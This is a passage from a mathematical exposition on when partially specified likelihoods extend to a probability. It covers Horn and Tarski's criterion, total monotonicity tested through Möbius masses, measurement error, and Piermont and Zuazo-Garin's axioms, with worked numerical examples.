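For the other direction, suppose there is no extension, so a customer can make a sure profit from Dana. On a finite state space, he can use whole numbers of tickets, because a small change in the quantities preserves the profit and he can scale up the trade. Let the A's be the tickets he sells and the B's the ones he buys. If his largest net payout in any state is m, add m copies of W to the B's (or −m copies to the A's if m is negative). Every state then belongs to at least as many B's as A's. But because his profit was sure, he took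 in more than m on the original trade, so the A's still have a larger total likelihood than the B's, and the test fails.

Local additivity is the special case of total monotonicity that compares a list of two disjoint events, A and B, with the single event A ∪ B, in both directions. In the judges example, each of these comparisons involves only one pair of judges, but the contradiction appears only in comparisons that involve all three pairs.

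Heifetz and Mongin (1998), in *The Modal Logic of Probability*, found a similar gap in formal logic. They studied a system, adapted from Robert Aumann's, for reasoning about statements of the form "the probability is at least α". Its additivity axioms split an event into only two parts at a time, and the system can't prove every statement that holds for all probabilities. They completed it by adding an axiom that compares two lists of events when each state appears in the same number of events on both lists.

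List comparisons also help when Dana buys at one price and sells at a higher one. Heifetz and Mongin cite a result by Suppes and Zanotti (1989) on when a probability lies between a lower and an upper likelihood for every event. The condition is that whenever two lists cover every state equally often, the lower likelihoods of one sum to no more than the upper likelihoods of the other. A gap between buying and selling prices makes this condition easier to meet, but prices can still fail it. Suppose Dana buys each disagreement ticket at 0.7 and sells it at 0.9. The three tickets cost her 2.1 and together pay at most 2, so no probability lies between her prices.

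### Why two algebras are easier than three

Horn and Tarski's criterion becomes much simpler when the measured events come from two algebras. *Finitely additive measures on Boolean algebras* (2025) studies when two finitely additive measures, one on each algebra, have a common extension. On a finite state space, two probabilities have one exactly when neither assigns an event a higher value than the other assigns to an event containing it.

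The proof puts all events from the first algebra on one side of a list comparison and all events from the second on the other. The comparison then has the form f ≤ g, where f depends only on the first algebra and g only on the second. For every number k, the event that f is at least k lies inside the event that g is at least k, so by the condition its probability is no greater. Summing over k gives the inequality that the criterion requires.

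In the judges example, the question "do X and Y disagree?" generates the algebra {∅, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, W}, and the other two questions generate similar ones. Apart from ∅ and W, no event in one of these algebras contains an event in another, so any likelihoods for two of the questions have a common extension. Once the third question is added, the simple condition is no longer sufficient.

The same problem arises in quantum mechanics because some quantities can't be measured together. *The extension problem for partial Boolean structures in Quantum Mechanics* (2010) considers three yes-or-no quantities, where experiments can measure the first with the third and the second with the third. If the two joint distributions give the third quantity the same distribution, some probability over all eight combinations reproduces both. One such probability makes the first two quantities independent given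 the third.

With four two-valued quantities, a probability over all sixteen combinations of values may not exist. Suppose experiments can measure each of the first two quantities together with each of the last two. Such a probability exists exactly when the measured distributions involving the third quantity extend to a joint distribution of the first, second and third, and those involving the fourth extend to a joint distribution of the first, second and fourth, with both giving the same joint distribution for the first two. Bell's inequalities express the restrictions this places on the measured correlations, and some quantum states violate them.

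### Comparisons without numbers

So far every failure has involved events that nobody measured. A different failure can occur when a person compares all events but gives only a ranking. Mackenzie (2019), in *A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with or without atoms*, lists the standard axioms for such a ranking:

- Order: she can compare any two events, and her comparisons are transitive.
- Separability: if C is disjoint from both A and B, then A is at least as likely as B exactly when A ∪ C is at least as likely as B ∪ C.
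- Monotonicity: adding states to an event never makes it less likely.
- Nondegeneracy: she considers at least one event strictly more likely than another.

Separability is de Finetti's additivity axiom. It is also the one that the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn violate.

De Finetti asked whether conditions like these ensure that some probability gives the same ranking. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that they do not, using a counterexample that ranks the events on five states, the smallest number for which one exists.

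One can build such a ranking from a lottery with 24 equally likely tickets:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 10 |

Suppose a person ranks all 32 events by their number of tickets. Exactly four pairs of disjoint events are tied, and she breaks those ties as follows:

| More likely | Less likely | Tickets in each |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} | {4} | 6 |
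| {1, 4} | {2, 3} | 7 |
| {3, 4} | {1, 5} | 11 |
| {2, 5} | {1, 3, 4} | 12 |

All other ties come from adding the same states to both events in one of these pairs, and she breaks them in the same direction, so separability holds. The ranking is also transitive, because no three events have the same number of tickets.

No probability gives this ranking. A probability that did would have to make each event on the left strictly more probable than the one on its right, so the probabilities in the left column would have a larger total. But each column contains states 1, 3 and 4 twice and states 2 and 5 once, so the two totals are equal.

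A ranking records which of two events is more likely but not by how much. If she had instead assigned a numerical likelihood to every event, local additivity would be ordinary additivity, and her likelihoods would already form a probability. The lottery's own probabilities almost represent her ranking. They never reverse one of her comparisons, and they fail only because they assign equal values to some events that she ranks strictly.

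Another condition on lists of events fixes the problem. If each state belongs to as many of the events E₁, …, Eₘ as of the events F₁, …, Fₘ, and each of E₁, …, Eₘ₋₁ is at least as likely as the corresponding F, then Fₘ must be at least as likely as Eₘ. Heifetz and Mongin credit this condition to Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg and to Scott (1964). Mackenzie calls it finite cancellation and notes that, on a finite state space, it is necessary and sufficient for a probability to represent the ranking. The lottery ranking violates it. The first three events in the left column are more likely than their counterparts, so {1, 3, 4} would have to be at least as likely as {2, 5}, but she ranks it lower.

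## Testing a capacity for total monotonicity

Total monotonicity, like Horn and Tarski's criterion, is a condition on lists of events, and there are too many lists to check one at a time. Lists in which one event contains another can be skipped, because dropping the smaller event leaves the inequality unchanged. Even without them, three states give 11 inequalities, five give 7,548 and seven give more than 2.4 trillion. Checking one number per event, called its mass, can replace checking all these inequalities, and for seven states there are only 128 masses.

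### The mass function

Suppose Dana has put a value on every event, so v is a capacity on all subsets of W. Part of an event's likelihood may already belong to smaller events inside it. The mass of an event is what remains after subtracting the masses of those smaller events:

$$m(A) = v(A) - \sum_{B \subsetneq A} m(B).$$

The mass of ∅ is 0, so the mass of a single state is its likelihood. The mass of {1, 2} is v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}). Continuing upward gives a formula that uses only the likelihoods:

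$$m(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} (-1)^{|A \setminus B|}\, v(B),$$

where |A∖B| is the number of states in A but not in B. This calculation is called Möbius inversion. To check the formula, add it up over all the subsets of A. If B lacks k of the states in A, then v(B) appears in the total with coefficient

$$1 - \binom{k}{1} + \binom{k}{2} - \cdots = (1-1)^k,$$

which is 0 unless k = 0. Only v(A) survives, so

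$$v(A) = \sum_{S \subseteq A} m(S).$$

Martin (2022), in *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*, compares this to finding the joint probabilities of two discrete variables from their cumulative distribution function. Both calculations start with running totals and take differences with alternating signs.

The masses always sum to v(W) = 1, but some can be negative. A probability has all its mass on single states. *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games* (Grabisch and Lorenzini, 2026) uses the standard name "focal element" for an event with positive mass.

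### Why the signs of the masses are enough

A capacity on a finite state space is totally monotone exactly when none of its masses is negative. Grabisch (2008), in *Belief functions on lattices*, credits this result to Shafer.

To prove it, take any list A₁, …, Aₙ and replace every likelihood in the inequality with a sum of masses. Consider an event S that lies inside at least one of the listed events. By the same count as for the states of a probability, m(S) appears exactly once on each side, so it cancels. What remains are the events that fit inside the union but not inside any one event on the list:

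$$v\Big(\bigcup_i A_i\Big) - \sum_{\emptyset \neq I} (-1)^{|I|+1} v\Big(\bigcap_{i \in I} A_i\Big) \;=\; \sum_{\substack{S \subseteq \bigcup_i A_i \\ S \not\subseteq A_i \text{ for every } i}} m(S).$$

If no mass is negative, the right side is at least 0, so every inequality holds.

For the converse, suppose v is totally monotone and A has at least two states. We apply the inequality to the events formed by removing one state from A. Their union is A, and the only subset of A contained in none of them is A itself, so by the identity the inequality reduces to m(A) ≥ 0. If A has only one state, m(A) is a likelihood, which can't be negative.

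The proof also limits how long the lists need to be. Testing an event with k states takes a list of k events, so on n states no list longer than n is needed. Grabisch cites a more general bound by Barthélemy, which is two fewer than the number of events. With three states, that bound is six, but lists of up to three events are enough.

### A pass and a failure

To run the test, list the values of v and compute the masses from the smallest events upward, stopping at the first negative one. There is no need to check separately that v never decreases as events grow, since nonnegative masses guarantee it. Here are two capacities on three states:

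| Event | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First capacity | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Its masses | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second capacity | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Its masses | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

The first capacity is totally monotone. The second isn't, although it satisfies all nine of the two-event inequalities. For example, the inequality for {1, 2} and {1, 3} is 1 ≥ 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.2, which holds with equality. By the identity above, the margin is m({2, 3}) + m(W) = 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so the positive mass on {2, 3} cancels the negative mass on W.

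With all three pairs on the list, W is the only event left on the right side of the identity, so nothing can offset it. The inequality becomes

$$1 \ge 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 - 0.2 - 0.1 - 0 + 0 = 1.3,$$

which is false by exactly 0.3.

This example contradicts a theorem as Kerkvliet and Meester print it. They state that v(W) = 1 and the two-event inequality together guarantee nonnegative masses, but the result they credit to Shafer also needs the inequalities for longer lists of events. The two-event condition is still useful, and the second capacity has dominating probabilities, such as the one with masses 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

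### The fast transform

Computing each mass separately repeats a lot of work. The fast Möbius transform instead goes through the states one at a time. For state 1, it takes every event that contains state 1 and subtracts the current value of the same event without state 1. It then does the same for state 2, using the updated values, and so on. For the first capacity the steps are:

| Event | v | After state 1 | After state 2 | After state 3 |
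|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| {2} | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| {1, 3} | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| {2, 3} | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| W | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The last column contains the masses. Each state appears in half of the 2ⁿ events, so n states take n·2ⁿ⁻¹ subtractions, compared with roughly 3ⁿ for the direct calculation. *Computational Aspects of the Möbius Transform* (Kennes and Smets, 2013) compares the two methods in the other direction, from masses to likelihoods. Leaving out the empty set, this method takes 5,110 additions for ten states and the direct calculation takes 57,002. For twenty states, the counts are about 10 million and 3 billion. The paper also shows that no other method in a broad class of methods that build up the sums in stages needs fewer additions.

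Even the fast method needs a value for every event, but far fewer values are enough if only a few events have positive mass. Chakrabarty and Huang (2012), in *Testing Coverage Functions*, study functions that give each event the total weight of all the sets that overlap it. If v is totally monotone, 1 − v(not A) is a function of this kind, and the weights are the masses of v. Their method splits the events into those that contain state 1 and those that don't, then splits each group by state 2, and so on, dropping any group whose total mass is 0. With s focal elements, this takes on the order of n·s values.

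Dropping a group is safe only if masses can't cancel, so the method assumes total monotonicity, the property one wants to test. One can still use it as a test by comparing the reconstructed function with v on randomly chosen events, though this catches only capacities that differ from their reconstructions on a sizeable share of events.

Proving that a capacity is not totally monotone can be much harder. Four likelihoods are enough to show a violation of the two-event inequality. But Chakrabarty and Huang construct a function in which every event with more than k states has negative mass, yet any set of fewer than 2ᵏ of its values is consistent with some function that has no negative masses. An analyst therefore needs at least 2ᵏ values to detect the problem.

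### When some events are unmeasured

Often v is undefined for some of the events in the formula. One can then apply the same recursion to the measured events alone, subtracting from v(A) only the masses of smaller measured events. *A Discrete Choquet Integral for Ordered Systems* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2011) shows that this gives a unique set of masses for any family of events.

If none of these masses is negative, one can place them on the measured events and give every other event mass 0. This produces a totally monotone capacity on the full state space that agrees with every measured likelihood. It also guarantees that some probability dominates the capacity, but not that any probability extends the measured likelihoods.

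A negative mass is conclusive only if M is closed under intersections, in which case it rules out every totally monotone capacity that agrees with v, and therefore every extension. Suppose such a capacity existed. For each of its focal elements S, the intersection of all measured events containing S is the smallest measured event that contains S. Moving the mass of S to this event changes none of the measured likelihoods, because a measured event contains S exactly when it contains the intersection. After these moves, all the mass lies on measured events and none of it is negative. The recursion has only one solution, so these must be the masses computed from v, which contradicts the assumption that one of them is negative.

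In Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's three-state example, the masses are 1/2 on {2}, 1/2 on each measured pair and −1/2 on W. The negative mass confirms that there is no extension. The family of measured events is also closed under unions, so it is a distributive lattice. For such lattices, Bílková, Frittella and colleagues (2022) give the equivalence between total monotonicity and nonnegative masses in *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic*, so one can state the condition using only the measured events.

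If the measured events are nested, every capacity is totally monotone. For example, if the events are ∅, {1}, {1, 2} and W, each mass is the increase in likelihood from one event to the next, which is never negative. Grabisch cites Barthélemy's result that every capacity is totally monotone only when the events form a single chain.

Without closure under intersections, a negative mass can occur even when an extension exists. Dana's tickets at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 have an extension, but the recursion gives W a mass of 1 − 2 = −1. This happens because the tickets overlap. Firm b's probability of 0.3, for example, is counted in the mass of both {a, b} and {b, c}.

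For such families, one option is to fill the gaps from below with the inner extension and compute its masses. Dana's tickets have already shown that a failure there doesn't prove that no probability exists. The same happens with the four-colour urn, where {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {1, 3} and {2, 4} each have likelihood 1/2:

| Events | Inner extension | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| Single states | 0 | 0 |
| The four measured pairs | 1/2 | 1/2 |
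| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | 0 | 0 |
| Events with three states | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| W | 1 | 1 |

Four masses are negative, but giving each colour probability 1/4 fits all the known likelihoods. As with Dana's tickets, the negative masses come from the overlaps. The inner extension gives {1} a likelihood of 0, while the uniform extension gives it 1/4.

Even when M is closed under intersections, the inner extension can fail the test although the measured masses pass it. For example, the only measured events besides ∅ and W might be rain, cloudy and sunshine, with likelihoods 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The masses of these three events equal their likelihoods, so none is negative. But the inner extension gives "rain or cloudy" a likelihood of only 0.3, so its mass is 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.3.

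Petturiti and Vantaggi give a test that works for any measured family. It treats the mass of every nonempty event as an unknown and looks for a solution to

$$\sum_{S \subseteq A} x_S = v(A) \;\text{ for each measured } A, \qquad \sum_S x_S = 1, \qquad x_S \ge 0.$$

A solution exists exactly when some totally monotone capacity agrees with v. If mass is allowed only on single states, this becomes the test for a probability. So if v fails the general test, it has no extension to a probability, but passing doesn't guarantee one. Dana's tickets at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7 pass with masses of 0.25 on a, 0.25 on b, 0.4 on c, and 0.05 on each of {a, c} and {b, c}, even though no probability fits them. At 0.7 each, the tickets fail because their likelihoods sum to 2.1, and the sum can't exceed 2 when no nonempty event is contained in more than two of the tickets.

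The two tests agree if M contains the complement of each of its events and the likelihoods of an event and its complement always sum to 1. Every focal element must then lie entirely inside or entirely outside each measured event. Moving the mass of each focal element to any one of its states therefore leaves the measured likelihoods unchanged and gives an extension.

The drawback is that there are 2ⁿ − 1 unknowns instead of n. Bhaskar and Kumar (2019), in *The Complexity of Partial Function Extension for Coverage Functions*, show that the equivalent problem for Chakrabarty and Huang's functions is NP-complete, and so as hard as the satisfiability problem. They also show that if a solution exists, there is one with no more positive masses than measured events, which is again easy to check.

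### Measurement error

Exact tests are too strict for likelihoods that come from actual choices. Suppose Dana's likelihoods come from a probability. The true mass of every event with two or more states is then 0, so small random errors will make about half of those computed masses negative. With more than a few states, her likelihoods will almost certainly fail the test.

An error in one value of v also spreads to the masses of other events. If the analyst records v({1}) as 0.01 too high, the mass of every event that contains state 1 changes by 0.01, upward for events with an odd number of states and downward for the rest. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (2026) contrasts this kind of representation, in which the components for nested events overlap, with the Fourier transform, whose components are orthogonal.

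If each likelihood may be off by up to ε, the mass of an event with k states may be off by up to (2ᵏ − 1)ε. For W, the limit is (2ⁿ − 2)ε because v(W) = 1 is exact, which gives 6ε for three states and 1,022ε for ten. Independent errors partly cancel. If they have a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard deviation of m(W) is about 0.05 for three states and 0.64 for ten. A negative mass on a pair of states can therefore be good evidence against total monotonicity, but the same negative mass on a ten-state event provides almost none.

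The masses also share the same errors, so it is better to judge them together by finding the smallest ε for which some totally monotone capacity lies within ε of every measured likelihood. This is another linear program. For the second capacity in the three-state example, the answer is 0.05. Raising the single states to 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 and lowering the pairs to 0.55, 0.55 and 0.35 brings the mass of W to 0 and leaves the others nonnegative. No smaller adjustment can work, since m(W) has to rise by 0.3 and can change by at most 6ε. Dana's values are therefore compatible with total monotonicity if they are accurate only to the nearest 0.1, but not if they are accurate to within 0.02.

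Petturiti and Vantaggi correct inconsistent likelihoods by minimising the sum of squared changes. In their example, {1, 2} has likelihood 1/4, {2, 3} has 1 and {2} has 1/2, so {2} is more likely than {1, 2}, which contains it. The mass of {1, 2} is −1/4. The closest consistent likelihoods are 3/8, 1 and 3/8 respectively, which raise that mass to 0. They point out that the correction depends on how one measures distance, and other scoring rules can give different answers.

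Finding the best correction can be hard when there are many states. Bhaskar and Kumar show that even approximating the smallest total change is NP-hard for their version of the problem. *Learning to Understand* (2024) instead estimates the masses from a limited number of noisy values. The method depends on having few nonzero masses, all on small events.

Floating-point arithmetic adds a much smaller error. One of Martin's examples has likelihoods of 0.1 for {a}, 0.2 for {c} and 0.3 for {a, c}, so the mass of {a, c} is 0. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 comes out at about −3 × 10⁻¹⁷, and a program that checks only the sign would reject a totally monotone capacity. Using exact fractions or treating such tiny values as zero avoids this.

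## Building the probability on the full state space

A capacity can be totally monotone and still have no extension. Take the measured events from Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's three-state example, with lower likelihoods:

| Measured event | ∅ | {2} | {1, 2} | {2, 3} | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Mass | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

No mass is negative, so some totally monotone capacity on all events agrees with these likelihoods. But no probability on all events does, because it would have to give 0.2 to each of the three states, for a total of 0.6 instead of 1.

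On the original states, total monotonicity guarantees only a probability that dominates the likelihoods. An exact match requires a further condition, which depends on whether M is closed under complements or under intersections. Total monotonicity alone is enough for an exact match only on a larger state space, whose states are the subsets of W.

### Families closed under complements

Suppose M contains the complement of each of its events, and v(A) + v(not A) = 1 for every measured A. If some totally monotone capacity μ on all events agrees with v on M, then v has an extension.

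To build it, compute the masses m of μ and divide each m(S) among the states in S, in any proportions. The masses are nonnegative and sum to 1, so this gives a probability p. Each event A receives all the mass of the subsets inside it, and perhaps some from subsets that are only partly inside it, so

$$p(A) \;\ge\; \sum_{S \subseteq A} m(S) = \mu(A).$$

The same holds for the complement of A. If A is measured, then μ(A) and μ(not A) sum to 1, and so do p(A) and p(not A). Neither inequality can then be strict, so p(A) = v(A).

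The sum condition also restricts μ. Every focal element lies entirely inside or entirely outside each measured event, so it lies inside a single atom of the algebra that M generates. Therefore μ is already additive on that algebra, and dividing the masses only determines the probabilities of states within an atom.

In the four-colour urn, Dana knows that half the balls are red or blue and that half are red or green. If a totally monotone capacity matches what she knows, each of its focal elements must lie inside {red, blue} or {green, white}, and also inside {red, green} or {blue, white}, so it can contain only one colour. The capacity is therefore a probability, and its likelihoods for "red or white" and "blue or green" must sum to 1, although she knows nothing about how the balls divide between them. If caution leads her to value a ticket on each at 0.3, her likelihoods can't be totally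 monotone.

The three-state family at the start of this section isn't closed under complements. Suppose Dana also assigned likelihoods to the complements, so that each event and its complement summed to 1. Then {1} and {3} would each have likelihood 0.6 but {1, 3} would have 0.8, so local additivity would fail. Because the complements are unmeasured, the conflict appears only when one tries to build the probability.

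The result is circular as a test for an extension unless μ comes from somewhere else, because every extension is itself totally monotone. It is useful when the analyst already has μ, for example when Dana has assigned a likelihood to every event and her likelihoods pass the mass test. The analyst can then find every event whose likelihood and its complement's likelihood sum to 1. These events form an algebra, because a focal element that lies entirely inside or outside each of two events also lies entirely inside or outside their union, and her likelihoods are a probability on that algebra.

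In Ellsberg's urn, suppose someone gives likelihood 1/3 to red, 2/3 to "black or yellow", 0 to black alone and to yellow alone, and 1/3 to "red or black" and to "red or yellow". The masses are 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}. The algebra consists of ∅, {red}, {black, yellow} and W, which are the same events that pass Epstein and Zhang's test.

### Families closed under intersections

If M is closed under intersections, the masses computed over M are enough to settle the question without an outside capacity. A measured event is covered if it is the union of strictly smaller measured events. In the three-state family, W is covered because it is the union of {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The event {1, 2} isn't covered, because the only smaller measured events it contains are {2} and ∅.

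Let M be closed under intersections, with v(∅) = 0 and v(W) = 1. Then v has an extension exactly when no mass is negative and every covered event has mass 0. The extension is unique on the algebra that M generates.

The proof looks at what is left of each measured event A after removing all the strictly smaller measured events inside it. Call this remainder A°. For the three-state family:

| Measured event | {2} | {1, 2} | {2, 3} | W |
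|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | {2} | {1} | {3} | ∅ |
| Mass | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

For each state w, the intersection of all measured events containing w is itself measured, so it is the smallest measured event containing w. The state w lies in the remainder of this event and in no other remainder. A measured event A contains w exactly when it contains this smallest event, so A is the disjoint union of the remainders B° of the measured events B inside it.

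Suppose p is an extension. Additivity gives

$$v(A) = \sum_{B \in M,\; B \subseteq A} p(B^\circ) \quad \text{for every measured } A.$$

These are the equations that define the masses, and they have only one solution, so p(B°) = m(B). The masses therefore can't be negative. A covered event has an empty remainder, so its mass is 0.

Conversely, suppose both conditions hold. An event B with positive mass isn't covered, so its remainder B° contains at least one state, and we can divide m(B) among those states. The probability of each measured event A is then the sum of the masses of all the measured events inside it, which is v(A).

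The nonempty remainders are the atoms of the generated algebra, and their probabilities must equal the masses, so the probability on that algebra is unique. An extension to all events can divide the mass of each remainder among its states in any way. In Ellsberg's urn, {black, yellow} has mass 2/3 and is its own remainder, so any split of that mass between black and yellow gives an extension. The extension is unique on all events exactly when every remainder with positive mass is a single state.

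In the three-state family, everything depends on the mass of W, which is v(W) + v({2}) − v({1, 2}) − v({2, 3}):

| {2} | {1, 2} | {2, 3} | W | Mass of W | Totally monotone? | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.3 | no | none |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | yes | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | yes | none |

Total monotonicity rules out a negative mass on W, but an extension requires a mass of exactly 0. A customer can exploit a positive mass as well as a negative one. In the last row, he buys tickets on {1, 2} and {2, 3} from Dana for a total of 0.8 and sells tickets on {2} and W to her for a total of 1.2. The payouts cancel in every state, so he keeps 0.4.

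Now suppose there is a fourth state. If states 1 to 3 are the three firms, state 4 might be that the town cancels the contract. The likelihoods are still those in the last row, but W is now {1, 2, 3, 4}. The masses don't change, because they depend only on which measured events contain which. But W is no longer covered. Its remainder, {4}, can take the mass of 0.4, so the extension is 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4. The customer's trade is no longer safe, since in state 4 he would owe 1 on W and collect nothing.

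Whether the same four likelihoods extend to a probability therefore depends on whether the smaller events exhaust the possibilities. An analyst who left cancellation out of the state space would wrongly conclude that no probability fits Dana's likelihoods.

### The equality behind the condition on covered events

The condition on covered events also has a form that doesn't mention masses. Whenever A₁, …, Aₙ and their union are all measured, inclusion–exclusion must hold with equality:

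$$v\Big(\bigcup_i A_i\Big) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq I} (-1)^{|I|+1}\, v\Big(\bigcap_{i \in I} A_i\Big).$$

The difference between the two sides is the total mass of the measured events B that lie inside the union but not inside any single Aᵢ. Each such B is the union of the smaller events B ∩ Aᵢ, so it is covered. If covered events have mass 0, equality follows. Conversely, if equality holds, we can apply it to all the strictly smaller measured events inside a covered event A. The difference between the two sides is then m(A), so m(A) = 0.

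*Semilattices, Canonical Embeddings and Representing Measures* (Cassese, 2010) calls functions with a property of this kind modular. Its extension theorem also covers infinite families and allows values in any commutative group, so "likelihoods" can be negative. The proof first extends the function to finite unions of measured events, then to their differences. It also follows that two finitely additive probabilities that agree on an intersection-closed family agree on the algebra it generates.

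Cassese's definition is stricter than an extension requires. It applies the equality to the smallest measured event that contains all the Aᵢ, even if that event is larger than their union. Suppose the measured events are rain, cloudy, sunshine and W, where W contains only these three states. The smallest measured event containing both rain and cloudy is W, so their likelihoods would have to sum to 1. The same would hold for the other two pairs and for all three events together, which is impossible. But the part of the proof that constructs the extension to unions uses the equality only where the union is measured, so for events it is enough to require the equality there.

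The weather example also shows why lists of two events aren't always sufficient. If rain, cloudy and sunshine each have a likelihood of 0.3, local additivity and the equality for two events hold trivially, because no two of these events have a measured union. But the three together cover W, which has mass 0.1, so no extension exists. Cassese attributes this problem to families that contain the union of several events but not the union of all but one of them. The equality for two events is enough when every union of measured events inside a measured event is also measured.

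On an infinite state space, a covered event has to be the union of *finitely* many smaller measured events, and the extension may be only finitely additive. *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2026) uses Horn and Tarski's criterion to construct an example with an infinite sequence of trials. Each trial has probability 0 of success, and the sequence with no successes also has probability 0. These events make up the whole space, but no finite number of them do, so a finitely additive probability can match all these values. Under this probability, a success is certain to occur, yet for every n the first success is certain to come after trial n. No countably additive probability allows this, because a countable union of events with probability 0 must have probability 0.

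### When total monotonicity is enough by itself

For a given intersection-closed family, every totally monotone likelihood function has an extension if and only if no nonempty event is covered. If none is covered, an extension requires only that the masses be nonnegative. If a nonempty event A is covered, the function that assigns likelihood 1 to every measured event containing A and 0 to the rest puts all the mass on A, so it is totally monotone but has no extension.

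That counterexample gives some nonempty events likelihood 0, which axiom A4 forbids. But even with A4, total monotonicity doesn't guarantee an extension. A preference with the likelihoods 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1 is totally monotone and satisfies all of Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's axioms (A1–A6), yet it has no extension.

When M is also closed under unions, A ∪ B is covered for any measured events A and B where neither contains the other. So some event is covered unless the measured events are nested. If they are nested, no mass can be negative and every capacity has an extension. Total monotonicity alone is therefore either unnecessary or insufficient for families closed under both unions and intersections, such as the lattices that Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's construction can produce.

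### Axiom A7 and Theorem 11

In their 2023 version, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin obtain an extension by replacing A6 with a stronger axiom, A7 (strong subjective independence). A7 applies to two lists Φ and Φ′ and a third list Ψ that represents their overlap, meaning that a list implies Ψ exactly when it implies both Φ and Φ′. Suppose a bet of 1 on Φ is as good as a bet of x on the combined list, and a bet of 1 on Φ′ is as good as a bet of y on the combined list. Then x + y must be at least 1, and a bet of 1 on Ψ must be as good as a bet of x + y − 1 on the combined list.

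Let A and B be the events for Φ and Φ′. The two indifferences give v(A) = x·v(A ∪ B) and v(B) = y·v(A ∪ B). A7 then gives v(A ∩ B) = (x + y − 1)·v(A ∪ B), and so

$$v(A) + v(B) = v(A \cup B) + v(A \cap B).$$

When the likelihoods are 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, x + y − 1 = 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, which is the likelihood of {2}, so A7 holds. When they are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1, x + y = 0.8, which is less than 1, so A7 fails.

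The second part of their Theorem 11 states that, under two conditions on the agent's reasoning, A7 holds exactly when a unique finitely additive measure extends v to the algebra generated by M. They prove this by deriving the equality above and then citing a theorem on lattices of sets from a book by Rao and Rao.

On a finite state space, Horn and Tarski's criterion gives a short proof. If M is closed under unions and intersections, we can replace any two events A and B in a list of measured events with A ∪ B and A ∩ B. By the two-event equality, the sum of the likelihoods stays the same, and each state still belongs to the same number of listed events. Repeating this step eventually makes the list nested, with the k-th event consisting of the states that belong to at least k of the original events. The sum of the original likelihoods therefore equals the sum of the likelihoods of these "at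 least k" events. Kelley uses the same identity for probabilities, and Cassese credits Horn and Tarski with proving that it is equivalent to the two-event equality.

Suppose every state belongs to at least as many of the B's as of the A's. Comparing the "at least k" events of the two lists and summing over k then gives Horn and Tarski's inequality, as it did for two algebras. The proof uses only the equality and the fact that v never decreases as events grow. So an analyst with a family of this kind doesn't need to check the total monotonicity inequalities, because they follow from the existence of the extension.

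The conditions in Theorem 11 are stronger than necessary for this argument. One is that combined lists correspond to unions. The other is what Piermont and Zuazo-Garin call articulation, which requires, among other things, that whenever Φ doesn't imply Ψ, some non-null list implies Φ and is disjoint from Ψ. In terms of events, if A isn't contained in B, some nonempty measured event lies inside A and outside B.

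Together the two conditions make M an algebra. For any measured event B, let C be the union of all measured events disjoint from B. If B ∪ C were not all of W, articulation would give a nonempty measured event disjoint from both B and C, which is impossible because C contains every measured event disjoint from B. So C is the complement of B. Since M is an algebra, local additivity already makes v a probability on it, so A7 adds nothing to A6 under the theorem's conditions.

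Their three-state example doesn't satisfy articulation, because no nonempty measured event lies inside {1, 2} and outside {2}. A7 is needed in families like this one. The theorem as stated doesn't apply to them, but the lattice argument does.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's December 2022 draft instead cites a theorem by König for the claim that any totally monotone function on an intersection-closed family extends to an additive function on the generated algebra, provided it is 0 on ∅ and never decreases. The claim is false as worded, and the likelihoods 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1 are a counterexample.

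The draft's proof gets the missing equality in another way. In the draft, the bets reveal likelihoods only for unions, and the proof defines the likelihood of an overlap by inclusion–exclusion. For two events, the overlap's likelihood is v(A) + v(B) − v(A ∪ B), so the two-event equality holds by construction. A separate axiom requires these computed values never to be negative and never to fall when the overlapping events grow.

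### A larger state space

Adding state 4 worked because we could assign the mass on W to it. The same construction works for every totally monotone capacity v on the events of W. Let the new states be the nonempty subsets of W. For each event A, let D(A) be the set of nonempty subsets of A. If one of the new states is the "true" one, D(A) is the event that it lies inside A.

These events are closed under intersections, since a subset lies inside both A and B exactly when it lies inside A ∩ B. None of them is covered, apart from the trivial case of ∅, because D(A) contains A as a new state, and A doesn't belong to D(B) for any strictly smaller B. The remainder of D(A) is therefore the single new state A.

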